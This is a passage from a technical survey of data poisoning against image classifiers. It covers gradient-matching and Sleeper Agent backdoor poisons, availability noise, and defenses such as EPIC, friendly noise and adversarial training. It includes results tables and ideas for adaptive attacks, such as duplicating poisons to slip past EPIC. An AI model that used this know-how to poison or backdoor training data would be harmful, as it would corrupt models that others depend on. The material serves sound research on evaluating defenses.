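| Poison budget | Poison fraction | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 1% | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 63.4% | 70.8% |
| 8/255 | 1% | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

Gradient matching did worse here than in 2020, which He and colleagues attribute to longer training, since the original experiments used only 40 passes. Making Sleeper Agent sharpness-aware raised its success from 31.5% to 49.3% with a budget of 8/255 and 1% poison. The sharpness-aware change also helped when the victim used a different architecture or optimizer. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, reduced the success of both versions of the targeted attack, but the sharpness-aware version still succeeded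 65.5% of the time.

### What the loss of a matched poison can be

A poison can have almost any loss and still match the target's gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's raw scores is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the label's entry. Suppose the target is an otter that the attacker wants labeled "dog", and the poison is a photograph of a dog. The probabilities and gradients below are for dog, otter and cat, in that order.

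| Image, all labeled "dog" | Probabilities | Gradient of the scores | Cosine with the target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target otter | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | −0.97, 0.95, 0.02 | 1.00 | 3.51 |
| Dog before perturbation | 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 | −0.02, 0.00, 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Dog, still well fitted | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | −0.02, 0.02, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Dog, badly fitted | 0.40, 0.60, 0.00 | −0.60, 0.60, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

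To match the target, the perturbation only has to shift the network's remaining doubt from cat to otter. It can do so without changing the loss. However, the badly fitted dog has a gradient 30 times as long and so moves the network much more. (A real network's gradient also has entries for all the earlier layers, which are harder to match.)

The objective alone therefore doesn't show whether a loss filter would catch these poisons, and Geiping and colleagues did not measure their poisons' loss. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons for CIFAR-10 and found that the smallest set that made the attack succeed had about 40 images, or 8%. Dropping the examples with the highest loss during training, at several thresholds, removed a larger number of clean images and failed to eliminate the effective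 poisons. Dropping the examples with the lowest confidence also failed.

The test shows that the effective poisons aren't reliably among the worst-fitted examples, but it doesn't show that their loss is ordinary. The same three researchers, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, found signs of raised loss in another paper, *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022). They plotted the training loss of a single image as they varied its perturbation. The perturbation that best matched the target's gradient lay in a small region of high loss, and the effective poisons together produced a sharp peak.

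The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues compared a poison with slightly different versions of the same image, while a loss filter compares it with the rest of the training set. A perturbation can raise an easy photograph's loss considerably and still leave it lower than that of many clean photographs that are blurred, unusual or mislabeled.

### What other filters can see

Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons spread out much like clean images of their class in feature space, the network's internal representation of each image. An outlier filter that discarded 10% of the poisoned class removed 248 of the 2,000 poisons, compared with the 200 that random deletion would have removed. Discarding 20% removed 467, compared with 400 at random. But this experiment used a poison fraction of 4%, so the poisons made up 40% of their class and largely determined what looked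 normal in it. At a poison fraction of 1%, they would make up 10% of the class, and an outlier filter might do better.

Sleeper Agent's poisons, which did make up a tenth of their class, were easier to find. In 2021, spectral signatures, a filter that removes images whose features are unusual along the direction of greatest variation, lowered the attack's success from 85% to 37% and accuracy by about two points. Activation clustering, which groups images by their features, lowered the attack's success to 15% but also lowered accuracy from 92% to 72%. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network, never identified the backdoored class.

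Yang and colleagues found a clearer signal in the gradients. After a few passes through the data, the effective poisons' gradients had moved toward the target's and away from those of their own class, yet they remained unlike one another. This is possible because the network has so many parameters. For example, if forty gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.3 with the target's and 0.09 with one another, their sum has a cosine of about 0.89 with the target's. Yang and colleagues' defense, EPIC, groups each class's examples by gradient during training and drops any example that is alone in its group. It greatly reduced the success of gradient matching and reduced accuracy only slightly.

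## Which training defenses survive gradient matching adapted to them?

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on poisons crafted for a victim with no defense. An attacker who expects a defense can usually account for it when crafting the poisons. Gradient matching uses a surrogate model to adjust the poisons' pixels, so the attacker can train the surrogate the way the victim trains, or pass the poisons through the defense before each adjustment.

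### Results before the attacker adapts

In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested several defenses against standard gradient matching on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the training data, limited perturbations to 8/255 and trained for 40 epochs.

| Defense | What the defender does | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trains normally | 25% | 92.48% | 15 minutes |
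| Gradient noise | Shortens long gradients and adds random noise | 2% | 70.34% | 16 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, light | Turns 25% of each batch into practice poisons | 4% | 91.48% | 113 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, heavy | Turns 75% of each batch into practice poisons | 0% | 87.97% | 146 minutes |
| EPIC, light | Drops examples with isolated gradients | 2.7% | 90.92% | 22 minutes |
| EPIC, heavy | Does the same with a stricter setting | 1.0% | 87.03% | 17 minutes |

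All the defenses nearly stopped the attack, but their drawbacks differed widely. The tests favored the defender because the poison budget was small and training was short. With a larger budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defense, 35% against light use of simulated poisons, 10% against light EPIC, and 0% against heavy use of simulated poisons.

### Data augmentation

Random crops and flips are part of ordinary training, so they protect the victim at no cost in accuracy. They also give the clearest example of a successful adaptation. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues restored most of the strength that gradient matching loses to crops and flips by applying the same operations during crafting. Because each crafting step uses a fresh random shift, crop and flip $t$, their attacker approximately solves

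$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,B(t(x+\delta))\,\big]$$

A perturbation that works for most crops is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to know which ones the victim will draw. The 250 crafting steps are plenty to average over random draws. Crops and flips are also easy to differentiate through, because each output pixel is a weighted average of a few input pixels.

Stronger augmentation does not help much more against Sleeper Agent, the backdoor version of gradient matching. In results that Liu and colleagues listed in 2022, it lowered the attack's success rate from 83.48% to 69.75%, with an uncertainty of about 11 points, and barely changed accuracy.

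### Gradient clipping and noise

A defender can also alter the gradients instead of the images. At each training step, the defender shortens the gradient $g$ if it is longer than a limit $C$, and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{g} = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right) + \xi$$

The method comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change a model. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied it as a poisoning defense in 2020 under the name "gradient shaping". According to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), Hong's group found that the noise added to the gradients provides most of the protection. Geiping's group tested a version that clips the average gradient of each batch.

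Clipping a batch's average gradient changes its length but not its direction, so the poisons stay aligned with the target. Noise changes the direction, but its effects partly cancel over many steps. In the earlier two-parameter example, the poisoned batch's gradient was $(1, 2)$ and the target's was $(3, 4)$, so their dot product was 11. Clipping the batch gradient to length 1 reduces the dot product to about 4.9. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 5, which is enough to hide the poisons' effect in any one step. But if the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the poisons' contributions would add up to about 490, while the total noise would have a standard deviation of only 50.

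The noise also distorts the clean gradients, so a defender who adds enough to block the poisons loses much of what the network would have learned from the clean data. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues could keep gradient matching below 15% success only by losing more than 20 percentage points of CIFAR-10 accuracy. Longer training recovers some of that accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data in 2022, noise reduced the attack's success from 45% to 2% and accuracy from 94.95% to 80.71%.

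Geiping and colleagues credit Veldanda and Garg (2020) with showing how an attacker can respond, which is to modify the gradients during crafting in the same way as the defender. For gradient matching, the attacker adds noise to the surrogate's gradients. This changes which poisons the attacker prefers. If the noise goes on the poisons' summed gradient $g_p$, which has $d$ entries, its cosine with the target's gradient $g_t$ becomes roughly

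$$\frac{\langle g_t, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\sqrt{\|g_p\|^2 + d\sigma^2}}$$

The standard objective ignores the length of $g_p$, but here a longer gradient matches better because the noise changes its direction less. An attacker who adapts in this way should therefore favor poisons with longer gradients, which often have higher loss.

Geiping and colleagues did not report success rates both with and without this adaptation, so their results don't show how much of the attack's strength it restores. Even without adaptation, some targeted attacks succeed despite the noise. In 2021, they tested the noise defense on a victim who retrained only the last layer of a network. Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, still succeeded 85% of the time, although the noise had lowered accuracy from 91.97% to 69.78%.

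### EPIC

EPIC lets the network train for 10 to 30 passes, then checks each class at regular intervals for examples with isolated gradients. To save time, it uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. From each class it picks a set $S$ of representatives that lie close to as many examples as possible, by maximizing

$$F(S) = \sum_i \max_{j \in S}\big(c_0 - \|g_i - g_j\|\big)$$

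where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $c_0$ is a constant large enough to keep every term positive. Each example joins its nearest representative, and the defender drops any representative that no other example has joined.

Using more representatives in EPIC lowers the attack's success but also the model's accuracy. With 200 passes and representatives equal to 10% of the data, EPIC cut the success of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3% and accuracy from 94.95% to 92.50%. With 30%, success fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.05%. In a separate test on Sleeper Agent, EPIC cut the attack's success from 78.54% to 11.55% and accuracy by about six points.

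Yang and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows the defense, EPIC, but they never modified an attack to get past it. They used poisons that earlier researchers had released, or generated new ones with the original methods. They also proved a theorem about how closely the training loss under EPIC follows the loss from training on the full data, but it doesn't cover whether an attack will succeed.

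Yang and colleagues support EPIC's resistance to an adaptive attacker only by argument. An attacker could get past EPIC only if the effective poisons' gradients formed clusters. The attacker could try to craft poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training, but Yang and colleagues expect this to take too much computation and perhaps weaken the attack. Starting from similar-looking images would not be enough, they say, because small differences between images can lead to very different gradients. They leave open whether an attacker could search for starting images that do produce clusters.

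Their argument doesn't cover a simpler option for an attacker who can add images, not just alter existing ones. The attacker can submit every poison twice. The two copies have the same gradient, so once EPIC has picked one as a representative, picking the other adds nothing to $F(S)$. EPIC picks something else instead and groups the second copy with the first. Since neither copy is alone, EPIC keeps both.

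The attacker would probably have room for the copies, because only about 40 of the 500 poisons that Yang and colleagues examined were effective. Adding a little noise to each copy would hide the duplicates, as in Koh and colleagues' attack on linear models. But gradient-matching poisons are sensitive to small changes, so the noise might move the copies' gradients apart or weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

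### Friendly noise

Liu and colleagues built a defense on the same sensitivity. If a poison matches the target's gradient only in a narrow region around its pixel values, then changing every training image slightly should break the match. Large random changes would also reduce accuracy, so the defender first looks for changes that do little harm to it.

After five passes of training, the defender searches for a large perturbation $\epsilon_i$ of each image that barely changes the network's predictions $f_\theta$:

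$$\min_{\|\epsilon_i\|_\infty \le 16/255}\; D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \epsilon_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|\epsilon_i\|_2$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. Liu and colleagues call the result "friendly noise". It tends to be strong in parts of the image where the network is robust and close to zero elsewhere. The defender computes it once and keeps it for the rest of training, but also adds fresh random noise at every step, for example by randomly moving each color value up or down by 16.

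In 2022 tests on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 16/255 and 80 passes, this reduced the success of standard gradient matching from 75% to 0% and lowered accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. The friendly noise may have contributed little, because uniform random noise of twice the strength also held the attack to 0% without it, with an accuracy of 91.61%. Other kinds of random noise at this strength lowered accuracy to about 89%. Each success rate comes from 20 poisoned datasets, so one target image changes the rate by 5 percentage points.

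Liu and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would have to account for too many noise patterns. With two choices for each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image, there are $2^{3072}$ patterns. This count is weak evidence, because an attacker only needs poisons that work for most patterns and can estimate that from random samples, as with crops and flips. The noise may still be hard to overcome because it is as large as the attacker's own perturbation and changes at every step.

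The paper on friendly noise tested an adaptive attack only with Sleeper Agent. The attacker added random noise to the poisons at each crafting step. In another version, the attacker also added friendly noise from earlier training runs, because the victim's friendly noise depends on a network that hasn't been trained yet.

| What the attacker adds during crafting | Success without the defense | Success with the defense | Accuracy with the defense |
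|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 83.48% | 21.52% | 89.76% |
| Random noise | 80.25% | 31.05% | 89.69% |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.08% | 30.50% | 88.42% |

Because the differences are within measurement uncertainty, Liu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attacks fail. That uncertainty is eight to nine points for each defended result, so a real gain of ten points would also be hard to detect. The backdoor still works on about 30% of triggered images, so "fail" is a strong word. Some of the apparent gain may not come from adaptation, since the unmodified attack reached 31.20% against the same defense in another of their comparisons. They reported no adaptive test of the single-target attack, which they had reduced to 0% success.

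### Training on simulated poisons

In 2021, Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning. Instead of perturbing each image to raise its own loss, their defender runs a small poisoning attack inside every training batch and then trains the network to resist it:

1. Randomly divide the batch into practice poisons and practice targets. A setting $s$ gives the share that become poisons.
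2. Give the practice targets a false label, namely the most common label among the practice poisons.
3. Run five steps of gradient matching on the current network, perturbing the practice poisons so that training on them would push the practice targets toward the false label.
4. Train on all the images with their original labels.

The defender doesn't know the real attacker's target, so it chooses new practice targets for each batch. It has an advantage over an attacker because it can use the exact network being trained instead of a surrogate.

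In the 2021 tests, heavy use of the defense ($s = 0.75$) reduced the success of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 0% and accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32%. It also increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. Plots of the networks' feature space suggest that a defended network treats poisons near the target as mislabeled images of the target's class, so they no longer pull the target into their own class.

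Simulated poisons protect best against attacks that resemble them. Geiping and colleagues also trained networks on random noisy patches as a defense against visible backdoor triggers. This lowered the success rate of a noisy trigger from 69.89% to 29.77%, but that of a small Firefox logo only from 79.68% to 66.06%.

#### The adaptive test

The 0% result was measured against an attacker who knew the defense. Geiping and colleagues trained the attacker's surrogate with the same defense and settings as the victim's network, then crafted poisons on it. Training the surrogate this way makes it better at estimating the gradients the victim's network will produce. They found this was the strongest attack on their defense. None of the 20 trials succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 14% with 95% confidence.

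Geiping and colleagues also tried including the defense in the crafting. At each step, the attacker applied the defender's perturbations to the poisons before computing the matching objective, much as an attacker would apply random crops. This made the attack weaker. They attribute this to gradient masking, where the gradient no longer leads the attacker toward better poisons, even if better poisons exist. Every crafting step here contains a randomized five-step search by the simulated defender, and its outcome varies from step to step.

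The weaker result is little evidence of whether the defense is robust. The attacker could still have chosen any poison that the simpler attack found, and knew more accurately what the victim would do. With a perfect search, this extra information should not have made the attack worse. The drop therefore suggests that the search failed, or that the simulated perturbations did not match the real ones well.

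The attack with the retrained surrogate gives better evidence of robustness, because the attacker optimized an ordinary matching objective, which made masking less of a problem. Geiping and colleagues also found that this defense became less effective as the poison fraction rose from 1% to 10% (every image in one class), so the attack was at least partly working. The value of $B$ on the robust surrogate would be a more direct check. If $B$ was low and the victim still classified the target correctly, the defense stopped well-made poisons. If $B$ stayed near 1, either the search failed or no good poisons existed within the budget.

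A more persistent attacker could have used more random starts. Geiping and colleagues crafted the poisons from only one, whereas the 2020 attack used eight, although they say that restarts help only a little. The attacker could also have averaged over many simulated perturbations at each step, matched gradients on several robust surrogates, or kept retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data, as Sleeper Agent does. Computing time probably limited what Geiping and colleagues could try, since training one robust surrogate and one robust victim took about eight hours, and every reported success rate needed 20 such pairs.

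### Ordinary adversarial training

Geiping and colleagues found in 2021 that an attacker could adapt gradient matching to overcome ordinary adversarial training by adding adversarial noise to the poisons at each crafting step, but only if the adversarial-training budget $\varepsilon_{adv}$ was smaller than the poison budget $\varepsilon_{poi}$.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, developed this into a full attack. Standard gradient matching fails against adversarial training for two reasons. The attacker crafts the poisons on an ordinary surrogate, whose gradients differ from those of a robust network. The victim also never trains on the poison itself, only on the worst-case version that the defender finds near it. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an adversarially trained surrogate, with parameters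 $\theta_r$, and try to match the gradient of the worst-case version:

$$\min_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_r, x+\delta+\delta', y),\; g_t\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta' = \arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{adv}} L(\theta_r, x+\delta+\delta', y)$$

Solving this directly is slow because the defender's perturbation $\delta'$ changes whenever the attacker alters a pixel. Zhang and colleagues split the problem into two easier goals. The unperturbed poison's gradient should match the target's, and the defender's perturbation should change the poison's gradient as little as possible. If both hold, the gradient of the worst-case perturbed poison must also match the target's reasonably well.

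For the second goal they use a shortcut. The defender moves each image toward higher loss, so if the poison already sits at a peak of the loss, the defender has nowhere to move it. The attacker therefore rewards high loss as well as alignment:

$$\min_{\delta}\; B(\delta) - \lambda\, L(\theta_r, x+\delta, y)$$

An attacker facing a loss filter or trimmed-loss training would want the opposite. The weight $\lambda$ was only 0.01 for CIFAR-10, so the poisons' loss may not stand out much. Zhang and colleagues call their poisons hard to detect because the network's accuracy during training looked normal, but they did not test whether a loss filter would find them. Combining a loss filter with adversarial training might force the attacker to choose which of the two to evade, although adversarial training also raises the loss on many clean images.

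#### Results from 2023

The victim models trained for 40 passes with an adversarial-training budget of 2/255, and the poison budget was 16/255. The attacker crafted all the poisons on a ResNet-18. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The perturbed target is the test image after the attacker has altered it too, by up to 2/255.

| Victim's network | Dataset | Standard poisons, clean target | Adapted poisons, clean target | Standard poisons, perturbed target | Adapted poisons, perturbed target |
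|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 32.5% | 97.5% | 35% | 97.5% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| VGG-11 | Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

The adapted attack clearly defeats this version of adversarial training when the victim uses the same architecture as the surrogate. It never fooled VGG-11 on a clean target, but the researchers ran only ten trials per dataset with that network. They did not try using several surrogate architectures at once, which had helped gradient matching work against VGG-11 in 2020. Their attack also did not account for the victim's random crops and flips, so it could probably be made stronger.

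The attacker needed a large amount of poison. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 40% of one class, and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, which is an entire class because the dataset has 200 equally sized classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust networks with more classes are easier to poison, but the larger share of the class could equally explain the difference.

#### How large the defender's budget must be

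Zhang and colleagues state that poisons can mislead an adversarially trained network on a clean target only if $\varepsilon_{poi}$ exceeds $\varepsilon_{adv}$. With a smaller poison budget, they expect an attack to work only on a perturbed target. They give no proof, but something like this is plausible. If the attacker moves an image by no more than $\varepsilon_{adv}$, the original image lies within the defender's search range around the poison. The worst-case loss in that range is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original image, so a network that fits the worst case must also fit the original. This limits what the network can learn from the poisons about their own class, but it does not rule out an error on some other image.

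Every poison budget tested, from 4/255 to 16/255, exceeded the defender's 2/255, so the experiments don't show whether a poison can work with a budget no larger than the defender's. A larger budget did not guarantee success. On CIFAR-10, poisons with a budget of 8/255, four times the defender's, sometimes failed.

A defender could respond with a larger budget, but accuracy would fall sharply. When Geiping and colleagues retrained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network in 2021, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 91.97% to 77.80% with a budget of 8/255, and to 58.98% with 16/255. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of only 2/255 in their tests, so their results don't show what their attack would do to a more heavily defended network.

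The length of training also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained eight robust networks for each of three durations on the same CIFAR-10 dataset with 1% poison. The attack on the clean target never succeeded after 40 passes through the data, but it succeeded 62.5% of the time after 60 and every time after 80. In the longer runs, the networks had begun to overfit, and their accuracy on perturbed test images was falling. Stopping earlier would have prevented the attack, but this test involved only one target image.

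In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that standard gradient matching still succeeded 60% of the time against their adversarially trained networks, compared with 75% without a defense. They trained for 80 passes over the data, and this longer training might also explain why their baseline was different.

An attacker who adapts to adversarial training has to be fairly sure that the victim uses it. Zhang and colleagues' adapted poisons succeeded only 40% of the time on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 95% for standard gradient-matching poisons. Adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people can recognize, and the adapted perturbations contain faint recognizable shapes, while the standard ones look like random noise.

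## Why does adversarial training weaken availability poisons?

Zhang and colleagues made adversarially trained models misclassify single target images by giving the poisons a perturbation budget several times the defender's. It is harder to lower accuracy on clean images in general, as an availability attacker must, because adversarial training limits how badly a model can fit the clean versions of its own training images. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, noted that adversarial training had worked against every previous availability attack on deep networks.

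These attacks usually perturb every training image slightly and leave the labels correct. Some lower each image's loss, while others raise it.

### Noise that makes images easy to fit

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimizing noise. The data owner trains a surrogate model and perturbs the images so that it fits them more easily:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{poi}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

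This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The owner alternates between training the surrogate and moving the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss. Eventually the noise alone is enough to predict the label. A network that later trains on these images can reach a low loss by using the noise, and its gradients then become too small for it to learn much about the objects. Clean test images don't contain the noise, so the network does badly on them.

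In Fowl and colleagues' 2021 comparison, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise, at a budget of 8/255, reached 19.85% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.56% after clean training. They also pointed out that the owner needs the whole dataset at once to update the model and the noise together. This is impractical for a social-media company, which receives its users' pictures over time.

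The noise doesn't have to be optimized. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, drew one random pattern for each class and added it to every image in that class. This lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.12%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Making the patterns took about six seconds. An earlier attack, which trains a separate network to generate the noise, took more than five days and lowered accuracy slightly less.

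Like many backdoor triggers, these patterns give the network an easy shortcut to the label. But networks differ in how readily they learn such shortcuts. In another of Tao and colleagues' tests, the random patterns had no effect on DenseNet-121, an image network with a different design.

### Noise that plants features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise starts from a network trained on clean data, whose parameters $\theta_c$ stay fixed. The attacker perturbs each image to raise its loss on this network:

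$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta_c, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

In a second version, the attacker assigns a wrong class $g(y)$ to each class $y$ and moves every image toward it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta_c, x_i+\delta_i, g(y_i))$$

Either way, the results are ordinary evasion examples, which the attacker releases as training data with their original labels. They have high loss on the fixed network, but a victim who trains on them can fit them easily.

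Suppose $g$ pairs dogs with cats. The perturbation gives the dog photographs faint patterns that networks normally use to recognize cats. Since the label is still "dog", the victim's network learns to associate these patterns with dogs. Clean cat photographs contain the same patterns, so the network classifies them as dogs.

Two experiments by Fowl and colleagues support this explanation. In one, the victim's network confused the same pairs of classes that the attacker had chosen. In the other, they relabeled each poison with the class that the fixed network assigned to it, and the victim's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The poisons therefore contained useful information about the classes, but had the wrong labels. A defender can't easily relabel them, because that requires a network trained on the clean data.

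The accuracy of 6.25% is below chance, which makes sense if the network has learned misleading features. On ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255, the first version of the attack lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the second, which assigns a wrong class to each class, lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the first version pushes images toward only a few of the 1,000 classes, so the planted features don't help the network tell the labels apart, and the network ignores them.

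### Why a loss filter has nothing to remove

By the end of training, the victim's ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the error-maximizing poisons, but only 6.16% of the same images without their perturbations. A loss filter scores only the perturbed versions, and nearly all of them have low loss. If it discards the 5% of each class with the highest loss, the defender retrains on the other 95%, all of which are also poisoned.

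Trimmed-loss training and a defense that removes the points learned fastest have the same problem. Tao and colleagues observe that even a perfect detector would be useless here, because it would leave no training data. If the dataset includes a few clean images, a loss filter might discard those first, since they lack the cue that makes the others easy to fit.

### Why the adversarial loss bounds the clean loss

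A defender who keeps all the images has to stop the network from relying on the noise. Adversarial training can do this if its budget is at least as large as the attacker's. As with targeted poisons, each clean image $x_i$ then lies within the defender's search range around its poisoned version, $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta_i$. Averaging over the dataset gives, for any parameters $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{adv}} L(\theta, \tilde{x}_i+\delta', y_i)$$

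Adversarial training minimizes the right side, which the defender can estimate from the poisoned data. The left side is the ordinary loss on clean images the defender has never seen. If training brings the right side down to 0.4, the average clean loss is at most 0.4, whatever noise the attacker chose.

Tao and colleagues prove this for whole distributions of data. They call the poisoned distribution close to the clean one if every clean example can be paired with a poisoned example that has the same label and lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. (The formal measure is the ∞-Wasserstein distance.) The proof then has two steps:

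1. Closeness is symmetric, so the clean distribution also lies within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one.
2. The adversarial loss on the poisoned distribution equals the highest ordinary loss on any distribution within $\varepsilon$ of it. The clean distribution is one of these, so its loss can't be higher.

The theorem holds for any classifier, including neural networks, and for any poison fraction. But it assumes that the attacker perturbs only inputs, not labels, and that the attacker and defender measure perturbations in the same way. If the attacker's budget is larger than the defender's, the clean images may lie outside the defender's search range, and the bound no longer applies.

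The defender must also find the true worst case for each image. Tao and colleagues approximated it with seven gradient steps, which may miss the highest loss. The bound is useful only if the adversarial loss is low on new data as well as on the training set, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### A planted cue in a linear model

A linear classifier shows how the defense makes a small cue useless. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and one feature is zero in all the clean data. The attacker sets this feature to $y\varepsilon_{poi}$, so its sign reveals the label. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight $w$, the cue adds $w\varepsilon_{poi}$ to the margin $y\theta^\top x$ of every training example.

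The defender's worst-case perturbation moves the feature by $\varepsilon_{adv}$ in the opposite direction. The cue then adds only

$$w(\varepsilon_{poi} - \varepsilon_{adv})$$

The table compares a cue of size 8/255 with a real feature of size 0.5.

| Adversarial-training budget | Margin from the cue | Margin from the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031w | 0.500w |
| 4/255 | 0.016w | 0.484w |
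| 8/255 | 0 | 0.469w |

With a budget of 8/255, the classifier gains nothing from the cue, no matter how many color values carry it, so any penalty on large weights pushes $w$ to zero. The real feature keeps 94% of its value. With a budget of 4/255, half of the cue remains, and the attacker can repeat it across the image. If all 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image carry the cue with equal weight, they add about $48w$ in total, so a weight of 0.02 on each is enough for a margin of about 1.

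Tao and colleagues analyze a more realistic linear model, in which the clean data already contain small useful features. One strong feature averages $y$, and $d$ weak features each average $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small. Every feature has random noise. An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can reverse the weak features, so that they average $-y\eta$, or exaggerate them to $3y\eta$. The accuracies below are for the best linear classifier when $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.01$, the noise has variance one and the defender's budget is also $2\eta$.

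| Training data | Accuracy on clean data, ordinary training | Accuracy on clean data, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Weak features reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Weak features exaggerated | 89.7% | 92.1% |

After the reversal, ordinary training gives the weak features negative weights, so on clean data they cancel out the strong feature's contribution. Adversarial training gives them no weight, because each is smaller than the budget. After the exaggeration, adversarial training effectively subtracts $2\eta$ from $3\eta$, which leaves the weak features with almost exactly the right influence. The first row shows that the defense has a drawback on clean data, where it ignores thousands of weak features that would have helped.

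### Results from 2021

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of poison, using a budget of 8/255 for both attacker and defender. FAT is a variant of adversarial training that starts with easier perturbations. Each accuracy is for clean test images and comes from a single training run.

| Noise added to the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAT |
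|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% | 87.43% |
| Generated by a trained network | 15.76% | 82.84% | 85.51% |
| Moves each image toward a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% | 86.05% |
| Lowers each image's loss on a fixed network | 61.35% | 86.74% | 88.98% |
| One pattern per class, toward a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% | 84.39% |
| One pattern per class, lowering the loss | 13.58% | 83.18% | 84.22% |
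| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% | 87.78% |

Adversarial training on poisoned data did about as well as adversarial training on clean data. The small differences in either direction mean little with one run each. Adversarial training on poisoned data still fell roughly 8 to 12 percentage points short of ordinary training on clean data, mostly because of the defense itself. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, so the defender's perturbations have to oppose the cue.

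Fowl and colleagues got a similar result in 2021. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01% on their class-targeted poisons, averaged over five runs, while none of the other defenses they tried reached 25%. Huang and colleagues reported about 85% for error-minimizing noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that this noise gives an image a low loss, but the defender can still raise the loss sharply with another small perturbation, so the network still has something to learn from the image.

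### What the defense costs

Adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 raised the error rate from 5.4% to 14.8%. Accuracy falls further on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet. Tao and colleagues add that the defense may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

It also takes much more computation. With seven search steps, each update needs about eight passes forward and backward through the network instead of one.

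A modest supply of clean images can be a cheaper remedy. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-10 images with error-maximizing poisons and trained normally:

| Share of clean images | Accuracy with the poisons included | Accuracy on the clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.34% | 82.30% |
| 20% | 88.23% | 87.90% |
| 50% | 92.20% | 92.48% |
| 80% | 93.65% | 93.90% |

With only 10% clean data, ordinary training performed as well as adversarial training does on a fully poisoned set, and the victim didn't need to know which images were clean. The poisoned images were useless for training but did little other harm. These figures suggest that adversarial training is worth using only if nearly all of the data might be poisoned.

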